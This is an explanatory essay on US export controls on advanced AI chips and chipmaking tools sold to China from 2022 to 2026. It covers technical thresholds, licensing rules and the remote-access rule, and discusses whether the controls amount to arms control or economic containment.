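# US chip export controls on China: arms control or economic containment?

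## The chip controls and how they have changed since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. China has never agreed to any of these export controls, which require sellers to get the US government's permission before shipping. For most of this period, the government has intended to refuse permission. Over four years, it has extended the rules to memory chips, to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and, since November 2026, to computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. It has also reopened sales of some chips it had blocked.

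### Who supplies the chips

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions, most of which can run side by side. An ordinary processor handles a few at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), or another chip built for the purpose, handles thousands. One such chip is still far too slow to train a large model, so developers link thousands of them in data centres, and they need more to run the finished model for its users. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the world's stock of this computing power, usually called "compute", at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

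More compute has tended to produce better models, a pattern that researchers call the scaling laws. The first chip rule came out a month before ChatGPT. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, recalls in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that officials were already planning around the scaling laws in 2021 and 2022. Some were certain that the laws would hold. McGuire thought this was only a strong possibility, but judged the controls worth having either way.

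Few companies can make an advanced AI chip, and most of them do only one step of the work. Nvidia, an American firm, designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. Fubon Securities estimated that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the first rule by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Part of that share is due to the speed of Nvidia's chips, and much of the rest is due to CUDA, its programming software. Customers who leave Nvidia have to solve many problems again that CUDA already solves for free.

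TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, it has the great majority of the world's capacity at the 3- and 5-nanometre generations (a smaller number means a newer, denser chip) and controls almost all of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three as effectively sold out. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor manufacturing.

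TSMC depends in turn on companies that make chipmaking tools. McGuire counts five that build the vast majority of advanced tools: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States. ASML's lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that cutting-edge AI chips require, as Allen and Goldston explain in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025). The other four make machines that lay down thin films of material, etch them away and inspect the result.

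A ban on finished chips alone might well have backfired by sending Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese chip designers, who lagged behind Nvidia partly because they had too few customers to pay for improvement. CSIS accepted this criticism but argued that the October 2022 package also blocked the ways Chinese designers could have taken advantage of the new business. They could not send high-end designs to TSMC, because TSMC uses American tools and would have risked losing them. Chinese factories also use American tools, which need the supplier's engineers and spare parts to keep running. A Chinese toolmaker working without American components would have had to repeat some seven decades of industrial development. SMIC, China's most advanced manufacturer of processors, reached mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel.

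### How an export licence works

An export control is a legal requirement to get permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The State Department licenses US weapons exports, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. AI chips fall under BIS's authority, which comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

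BIS can require a licence for an item by describing it in technical terms on the Commerce Control List. It can also require one for sales to a particular company or institution by naming it on the Entity List, the US register of organisations it regards as acting against American security or foreign policy. Some requirements depend on what the buyer will do with the goods, such as build a supercomputer. Others cover services. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China, even where no controlled American product is involved. The China rules use all of these methods. BIS can also impose a requirement by writing privately to a single company, as it did with Nvidia and its rival AMD shortly before the first rule.

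A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies for a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application together with other departments. Officials either weigh the application on its facts, which is called case-by-case review, or refuse it unless there is a special reason to approve, which is called a presumption of denial. Under the first rule, suppliers of advanced factories in China faced a presumption of denial if the factory had a Chinese owner and case-by-case review if it belonged to a foreign multinational, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

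CSIS described the new licence requirement for high-end chips as a ban in practice. That was fair in 2022, but the legal difference between the two has since mattered. In October 2023 BIS clarified that it can still consider and approve individual cases under a presumption of denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The government can therefore start approving sales of a chip it previously refused without taking the chip off the control list, and in January 2026 it opened the way to do this with Nvidia's H200.

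BIS has issued its main chip rules as "interim final" rules, which it can enforce before the public has finished commenting. *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, records that BIS did this partly to keep buyers from stockpiling. Buyers have sometimes stockpiled anyway. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new limits closed off that market.

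### The Huawei precedent

The controls reach chips made in Taiwan only through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. In May 2020, under the first Trump administration, BIS expanded the rule to target Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Any manufacturer in the world that used American tools to make chips for Huawei became subject to US export controls. McGuire says officials wanted to slow the spread of Huawei's 5G base stations and realised they could do so by cutting the company off from TSMC. The measure forced HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, out of the market for several years.

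Biden's officials used the same mechanism as the Huawei measure, but in McGuire's account the 2022 rule denied some chips to all of China rather than all chips to one company. One reason for the wider target was that named customers had evaded earlier bans. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, but CSIS reports that the university kept building leading supercomputers with banned Intel chips obtained through shell companies.

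Later revisions have expanded the jurisdiction the US claims. Since December 2024, it has covered certain foreign-made tools if they contain any American-origin chip. BIS counts a chip as American-origin if American machines helped make it, and Allen and Goldston point out that this includes effectively every chip on earth.

### Dutch and Japanese participation

Even so, Washington did not control every chokepoint, because ASML and Tokyo Electron answer to the Dutch and Japanese governments. After the October 2022 rule, an American official told Reuters that unilateral controls would lose their effect over time if other countries did not join. The United States negotiated terms with Japan and the Netherlands, and in 2023 both tightened their controls on chipmaking tools. The Dutch government also blocks ASML from exporting its EUV machines to China. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*,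 this should in principle keep Chinese factories from producing chips at two and three nanometres.

This cooperation takes place outside older export-control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree unanimously on lists of sensitive goods. It is also incomplete, because the research firm Rhodium Group noted in *Back to the Future* (July 2025) that ASML and Tokyo Electron had continued to service machines that SMIC was using to produce advanced chips. American pressure helps hold the arrangement together. When BIS widened the foreign direct product rule in December 2024, it exempted countries whose own controls matched US policy. The policy is therefore not purely unilateral, since several governments coordinate on supply, but it is still one-sided towards China.

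### Chronology

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools to make advanced chips, and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence.
- 2023: Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on chipmaking tools.
- October 2023: BIS extended the controls to the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had modified for China to fall just below the 2022 limits. It also began to require licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.
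- December 2024: BIS added HBM and more chipmaking tools, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: In its last week the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers, with China in the most restricted. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
- April 2025: BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. In July the administration reversed itself, and it approved sales in August in return for a share of the proceeds.
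- Autumn 2025: Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a one-year trade truce. Washington suspended a new rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, Beijing suspended new limits on rare-earth exports, and the main chip and tool controls stayed in force.
- December 2025: Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD a comparable chip, to China for a 25 percent fee to the US government, as a legal note on JD Supra recounts.
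- January 2026: BIS put that decision into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved chips up to the H200's level from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sellers still need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. Lawyers saw a clarification more than a new curb, as Liu reported in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026).
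- 16 November 2026: BIS filed an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. It requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

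Until January 2025 nearly every step tightened the rules. Under this approach, which Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place", the United States keeps the limit on the chips China may buy fixed while American chips improve, so the gap widens. The firm saw the H20 reversal as a possible shift to a "sliding scale", under which American companies may sell China better chips as Huawei's chips improve. The aim is to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's products and so deprive Huawei of customers. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the H200 decision in similar terms, saying in a bureau press release that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. McGuire, who opposes the sales, says the H200 is much more advanced than anything the Biden administration was willing to let China buy.

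Trade bargaining also shaped the timing of the controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS reportedly held back new controls on China during the tariff talks of summer 2025. In July, BIS dropped new licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. Rhodium Group therefore separates "foundational" controls, such as those on chipmaking tools, from "transactional" ones that the administration imposes to trade them away. The H20 ban is hard to classify because officials said in July 2025 that it had been a bargaining chip all along, but according to Rhodium Group, no one had said so before.

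By 2026 an application to ship H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in China could get case-by-case review, while an application to ship the same chips to that company's data centre in Malaysia met a presumption of denial. The November rule targeted the remaining route, renting the chips instead of buying them. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) linked the rule's timing to the resignation a week earlier of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which had heightened concern about Chinese access to Nvidia chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI).

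McGuire, speaking before the November rule, called the Trump administration's record incoherent. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees an uneven but clear long-term expansion of the controls. That reading fits the indirect routes to compute, which BIS has continued to close, though slowly. It fits direct sales to China much less well, since the government is now willing to consider more powerful chips than it was in 2024. The controls on chipmaking tools have changed little. McGuire saw no update to them under Trump, although in September 2025 BIS did withdraw the standing permission under which Samsung and SK Hynix had supplied their Chinese factories with American equipment.

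### Two questions

American officials have given more than one purpose for the controls. In October 2022 BIS said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, to improve its military decision-making and to commit human rights abuses. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and chip design, and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." The BIS account describes a limit on dangerous military capability, as in arms control, although arms control usually involves the consent of both sides. Raimondo's account is closer to economic containment, which aims to hold back a rival's growth and technology regardless of what its military does.

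The other question is how the controls would affect any future negotiations between the United States and China to limit how much compute states or companies can use for AI. The controls might make an agreement easier to reach by giving Washington something to offer and by keeping chips in a supply chain that inspectors could follow. They might also make it harder if they convince Beijing that any limit on compute is an American attempt to keep China behind, and if they push Chinese companies to build a separate supply chain that outsiders can't see into.

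## What the rules restrict

The China rules cover advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools, work by American citizens and companies, certain end uses and certain places. One sale can fall under several of these. An American supplier needs a licence to send even an ordinary replacement bolt, which is on no control list, to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. Most of the thresholds are numbers, and small differences in them have decided which products China could buy.

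### The tests for chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added entry 3A090, for advanced AI chips, to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. Its processing power had to be at least 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip handles). It also had to be able to transfer data to and from other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

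Multiplying by bit length stops a chip's score from depending on the precision its maker quotes. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a score of 4,992. The connection speed mattered because linked chips have to exchange results constantly during training. The A100's connection runs at exactly 600 GB/s, so the chip met both thresholds.

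Nvidia needed to lower only one of the two figures. It slowed the connection to 400 GB/s, kept the processing power the same and sold the chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, which scores 15,824 (989 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 bits), to make the H800. The H800's processing power was more than three times the threshold, but the chip still fell outside the new entry.

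BIS dropped connection speed from the test a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. Two measures replaced the old pair:

- Total processing performance (TPP) is the same product as before: trillions of operations per second × bit length.
- Performance density is TPP ÷ the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

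A data-centre chip now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The density measure is meant to stop companies from splitting a big chip into small ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,956, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would still need a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Connection (GB/s) | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
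| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 814 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 814 | 19.4 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just short of the 2023 rule's limits. Below its main thresholds, the rule sets a lower band for data-centre chips. Exporters must notify BIS before sending chips in this band to China, and BIS can then demand a licence. The band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 misses the first combination by 32 points of TPP and the second by 0.3 of density.

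The rules also restrict some consumer products. Chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, but Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scores about 5,285. Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China.

Neither test measured how fast a chip can read its own memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. The H20 reads memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the standard H100's 3,350 GB/s. BIS therefore could not rely on the published thresholds when it restricted the H20 in April 2025. Its letter to Nvidia named the H20 and also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed.

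### High-bandwidth memory

Until December 2024, a Chinese designer could still buy foreign HBM and package it with a Chinese processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the same control-list entry as the chips. It covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of package. All HBM then in production exceeded that limit. A stack of HBM3, the generation used with the H100, delivers 819 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7.4 GB/s per square millimetre.

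The HBM restriction applies to memory sold separately. If a manufacturer has packaged the HBM with a processor, BIS judges the finished chip by its TPP and performance density. A Chinese company could therefore buy an H20 containing HBM that it could not buy separately.

### Factories and chipmaking tools

For chipmaking, the main thresholds describe the factory and not the goods it is buying. The October 2022 rule covers any factory in China that makes at least one of the following:

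- logic chips, which do the processing, at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, or with transistors that rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat
- NAND chips, which store data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers
- DRAM chips, the fast working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or less

BIS has since restated the DRAM limit in terms of the size of each memory cell and how densely the cells are packed.

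A supplier needs a licence for anything subject to US export rules, even bolts, if it knows the goods will help develop or produce chips at such a factory. If the supplier does not know what the factory makes, it still needs a licence for chipmaking tools, materials, software and know-how. The rule also covers goods for Chinese companies that build chipmaking tools, which makes it harder for China to replace foreign machines.

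BIS justified these limits on military grounds, but the thresholds do not distinguish military chips from others. A factory that makes 14-nanometre processors for phones or 128-layer storage chips for laptops falls under the rule even if it has never made an AI chip.

Some chipmaking tools need a licence whatever the Chinese customer makes with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created one control-list entry for such tools in 2022 and has added many since. The law firm Covington counts eight new entries and eight revised ones in the December 2024 rule, covering high-bandwidth memory (HBM), tools, and the related software and know-how (*US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor*, 2024).

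Foreign-owned factories in China get case-by-case review only if the owner is based in the United States or a close partner country. Samsung and SK Hynix lost their standing permission in 2025 and now hold one-year licences, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) by Introl, a data-centre services company. Introl says the change has made tool shipments to their Chinese factories less certain.

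### Work by Americans

The 2022 rule requires "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before they ship goods to an advanced Chinese factory, arrange for someone else to ship them, or service the factory's equipment. Without limits on people, a factory could have replaced its American machines with foreign ones and hired Americans to run them. Under the rule, an American engineer on the staff of such a factory would need a licence even to repair a Japanese machine.

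The legal basis for restricting Americans' help with advanced chips is narrower than the restriction itself. The Export Control Reform Act provides for controls on Americans' activities related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, foreign military intelligence and a few other things. It does not mention chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) linked chips to these controls by giving notice that help with advanced chips "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. Previously, the controls generally applied only to Americans who knew they were contributing to a weapons programme. BIS argued that this is too hard to know because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian firms and the armed forces share technology.

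In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or close partner countries. An American employee of ASML no longer needs a personal licence, though ASML still has to follow Dutch export law.

### Supercomputers

A buyer can also build a powerful computer out of many weaker chips, so the 2022 rule restricts the finished system. It defines a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and has a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit numbers). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. The volume limit, equal to a room 64 feet by 65 feet with a 10-foot ceiling, is meant to distinguish a single machine from scattered ordinary servers.

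An H100 can do about 67 trillion double-precision calculations per second, so some 1,500 of them reach the limit. An H20 is very weak in double precision but does 44 trillion single-precision calculations per second, so about 4,500 in one hall would also qualify. Before the April 2025 letter, the H20 needed no licence by itself, but even then a supplier who knew that its chips were going into such a system in China would have needed one.

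BIS forecast that the rule would add only five licence applications a year for supercomputers, compared with 1,600 for the new chip entries.

### Chips made outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule brings chips made in Taiwan under US export law. Suppose that a company in Shanghai designs a data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and asks TSMC to manufacture it in Taiwan for use in China. BIS's authority over the chip follows in four steps:

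1. The chip's TPP is above 4,800, so it is of a type that BIS controls.
2. TSMC makes it in a plant whose essential equipment includes machines based on listed American technology, such as etching machines from Lam Research. The chip therefore counts as a "direct product" of that technology, even if it contains no American part.
3. TSMC knows that the chip will go to China. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a manufacturer cannot protect itself by declining to ask.
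4. The chip is now subject to US export rules. TSMC needs an American licence to ship it from Taiwan to China, and BIS will presumably refuse.

The Shanghai company may need an American licence even earlier. If it used American software to create its design, the 2022 rule requires a licence to send that design out of China for manufacture, even though the design is its own. If the company doesn't have that licence, TSMC may not lawfully do anything further with the design.

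In 2022 BIS applied a stricter version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology, seven national supercomputing centres, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. If one of them is a party to the sale, any chip from a plant that depends on the listed American technology needs a licence, regardless of the chip's performance.

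A manufacturer may struggle to tell what a design is for or who is behind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore shifted the burden of proof in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Manufacturers and packaging companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if a trusted company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an A100 has 54 billion). In November 2026 BIS removed some of these options for designers in countries to which AI chip exports need a licence.

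### Countries and headquarters

The 2022 chip rule named China. Since November 2023, the rules have relied on Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an American arms embargo. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Hong Kong counts as part of China. Macau is not in the group, so BIS names it separately.

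Although China is in this group, US law still treats AI chips as dual-use goods rather than weapons. BIS licenses them on that basis and uses the arms-embargo list only to identify the restricted customers. The restrictions apply to any company that is headquartered in one of these places, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips are going, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

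Exporters also need a licence to ship chips to many countries outside D:5, whoever the customer is. These include Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are on other American lists of countries of concern.

### Conditions for selling the H200

The January 2026 rule left the 2023 thresholds in place and set a second, higher ceiling. BIS will consider case by case applications to sell a chip to customers in China or Macau if its TPP is less than 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is less than 6,500 GB/s. The H200 falls under the ceiling, with the same TPP as the H100, 15,824, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 is well over both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

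The seller also cannot send China and Macau more than half as much of a product, measured in total TPP, as it has delivered to customers in the United States since the product went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, the limit would be 500,000. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have a limit of zero because it would have no American sales. The seller must certify that exports will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.

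Before export, an independent laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It checks that the chips' processing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed match the application. Chips manufactured in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States before going to China, which also lets the US government collect its 25 percent. Applications to ship directly from another country still face a presumption of denial.

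The remaining conditions concern the customer. The seller must:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no such user will get remote access to them
- describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking its own customers
- list any intended cloud customers in, or with headquarters in, China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran
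- if the buyer rents out computing power, verify that it will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a finished model) to undisclosed users without permission

These customer conditions resemble a limit on military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the volume and supply conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a purpose that would apply even if every Chinese buyer were civilian.

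Meeting all the conditions earns a review and not an approval. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

### Remote access

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they could not buy. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014.

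The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the party doing so knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. The rule does not require a licence for the rental itself, but if the data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator has to get the licence for the chips.

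The threshold for a significant volume is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, according to both law firms that have analysed the rule, Wiley and Morrison Foerster. Dividing by the H200's TPP gives its size in chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H200s

About 333 B200s would be enough to reach the threshold. The world's stock, estimated earlier at 15 million H100 equivalents, is roughly 20,000 times as large, so the rule applies well below the scale of the biggest AI projects. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. They also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made equipment with only a small share of American content.

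The rule still has gaps. It covers only chips above the control-list thresholds, so it doesn't apply to a data centre full of H20s. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. Renting also remains easier than buying on paper, because the Bureau of Industry and Security will consider rental licence applications case by case, whereas a Chinese company that wants to buy the same chips for its own data centre abroad faces a presumption of denial.

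The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. The commerce secretary can add other countries to this list. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

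The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already renting large volumes to Chinese-headquartered companies by then have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, and the 90 days are for existing data-centre services. Press accounts have confused some of these details, with Johnson describing the restrictions as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries and the 90 days as time for companies with pending chip sales.

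How far BIS can go by this route is open to dispute. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "significant but contestable".

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would write BIS's authority over rented computing power into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the bureau would no longer have to regulate it through chip shipments. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, Introl reported, but it still needed Senate approval. BIS cited its existing powers under the 2018 act for its November rule and did not rely on the bill.

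The MATCH Act, another proposal in Congress, would press allied governments to align their controls on chipmaking tools with American ones. This would narrow the differences that have let Dutch and Japanese companies sell or service equipment in China when their American competitors could not.

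## What counts as arms control

Rulers have tried to limit weapons for centuries, but the modern theory of arms control dates from about 1958 to 1962. Disarmament talks had produced almost nothing since 1945, and strategists in the United States and Britain began looking for smaller measures that could make nuclear war less likely while the Cold War went on. The standard definitions still come from two 1961 books, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* and Hedley Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race*.

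### The 1961 definitions

Schelling and Halperin argued that enemies share a military interest in avoiding a war that neither side intends, reducing the costs and risks of competing in arms, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), a post on a specialist blog, calls this the most widely used definition of arms control. Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* quotes a shorter version from Schelling and Halperin's book, which says the essential feature is "the recognition of the common interest, of the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation". Krepon's *Hedley Bull* (2012) gives Bull's definition as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy". Bull's definition covers the number and kind of weapons a state has, where it deploys them and how it uses them.

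By the two books' combined criteria, arms control requires a military object, an interest the rivals share, and some prospect that each will respond to the other's restraint.

Chips are hard to classify as military objects because most of them have civilian uses. Another definition from the same period, by Robert Bowie, covers them more easily. Bowie counted any deal in which several states regulate part of their "military capability or potential", and compute could well count as military potential. But he was describing states that regulate their own potential, so his definition does not cover a state that regulates only its rival's. *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2009) uses almost the same wording as Bowie.

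The shared interest does not depend on trust. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that rivals may struggle to reach any real understanding unless both can admit their distrust. Hostility between Washington and Beijing therefore doesn't rule out arms control. Schelling also argued that arms control need not mean fewer weapons. If submarine-launched missiles are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, for example, both sides might be safer with more of them, even at a higher cost.

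Even if keeping compute from China makes war less likely, as a defender of the chip controls could argue, the controls could still belong under deterrence rather than arms control. Preventing war is the main aim of arms control, but Jervis distinguishes wars that start because each side fears a surprise attack, where the remedy is mutual reassurance, from wars that start because nobody deters an aggressive state, where the remedy is strength. He connects arms control with reassurance, and observes that against a highly aggressive rival, good military policy will often not be good arms control.

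### Whether arms control needs an agreement

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty, detailed negotiations or rights of inspection. Schelling called this moratorium a genuine case of arms control, because each side was holding off while the other did and would probably resume if the other resumed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

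Schelling thought much arms control might come about when one side does something, or stops doing something, and lets its rival know that it will continue only as long as the rival does something comparable. He believed the superpowers already had several such understandings, including keeping their bombers to recognisable patrol lines and not jamming each other's military communications.

Tacit limits have to be simple enough for a rival to recognise by watching. Schelling expected a halt to all nuclear tests to last longer than a halt to tests of certain sizes at certain altitudes. The thresholds in the chip rules are too specific to work this way, since no government could work out from American behaviour alone that it should match a performance density of 5.92. The rival also has to understand the purpose of the restraint, or it cannot tell what would count as a matching step. American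 officials have described the chip controls both as a limit on weapons and as a way to stop China from catching up, and these two purposes call for quite different responses.

Later writers disagree about how broadly to define arms control. Larsen and Wirtz allow that it can be unilateral and that cooperation can be implicit. One of their examples is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992, in which Washington and Moscow each announced cuts without negotiating a treaty. An encyclopedia entry, *Arms Control and Arms Race*, calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron" but accepts a unilateral first step if the state taking it aims for mutual limits. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define arms control as agreements between states, yet their examples include the tacit restraint that both superpowers showed over anti-satellite weapons and neutron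 bombs.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about wording. None of these writers insists on a signed treaty, and all of them treat reciprocity as central. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

### Neighbouring policies

Several other policies also leave a rival with fewer weapons, or worse ones:

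- **Disarmament** reduces or abolishes weapons. Arms control may do so too, but it may instead restrict how states deploy or use the weapons they keep.
- **Disarmament by force** removes a state's weapons against its will, as the United Nations did in Iraq in the 1990s.
- **Supply-side denial** withholds the inputs that a rival needs, without its consent.
- **Non-proliferation** keeps a dangerous technology from spreading to those who lack it, by agreement or by denial.
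- **Economic warfare** attacks a rival's economy because its military power depends on it. Economic containment has a similar target, but it aims to slow growth rather than to do immediate damage.

These policies overlap, especially on non-proliferation. Lamberth and Scharre count the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as arms control. *Arms Control and Arms Race* also counts "supplier cartels", in which the states that lead in a weapons technology agree not to export it to anyone else. It describes the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies set up in 1987, as the purest example.

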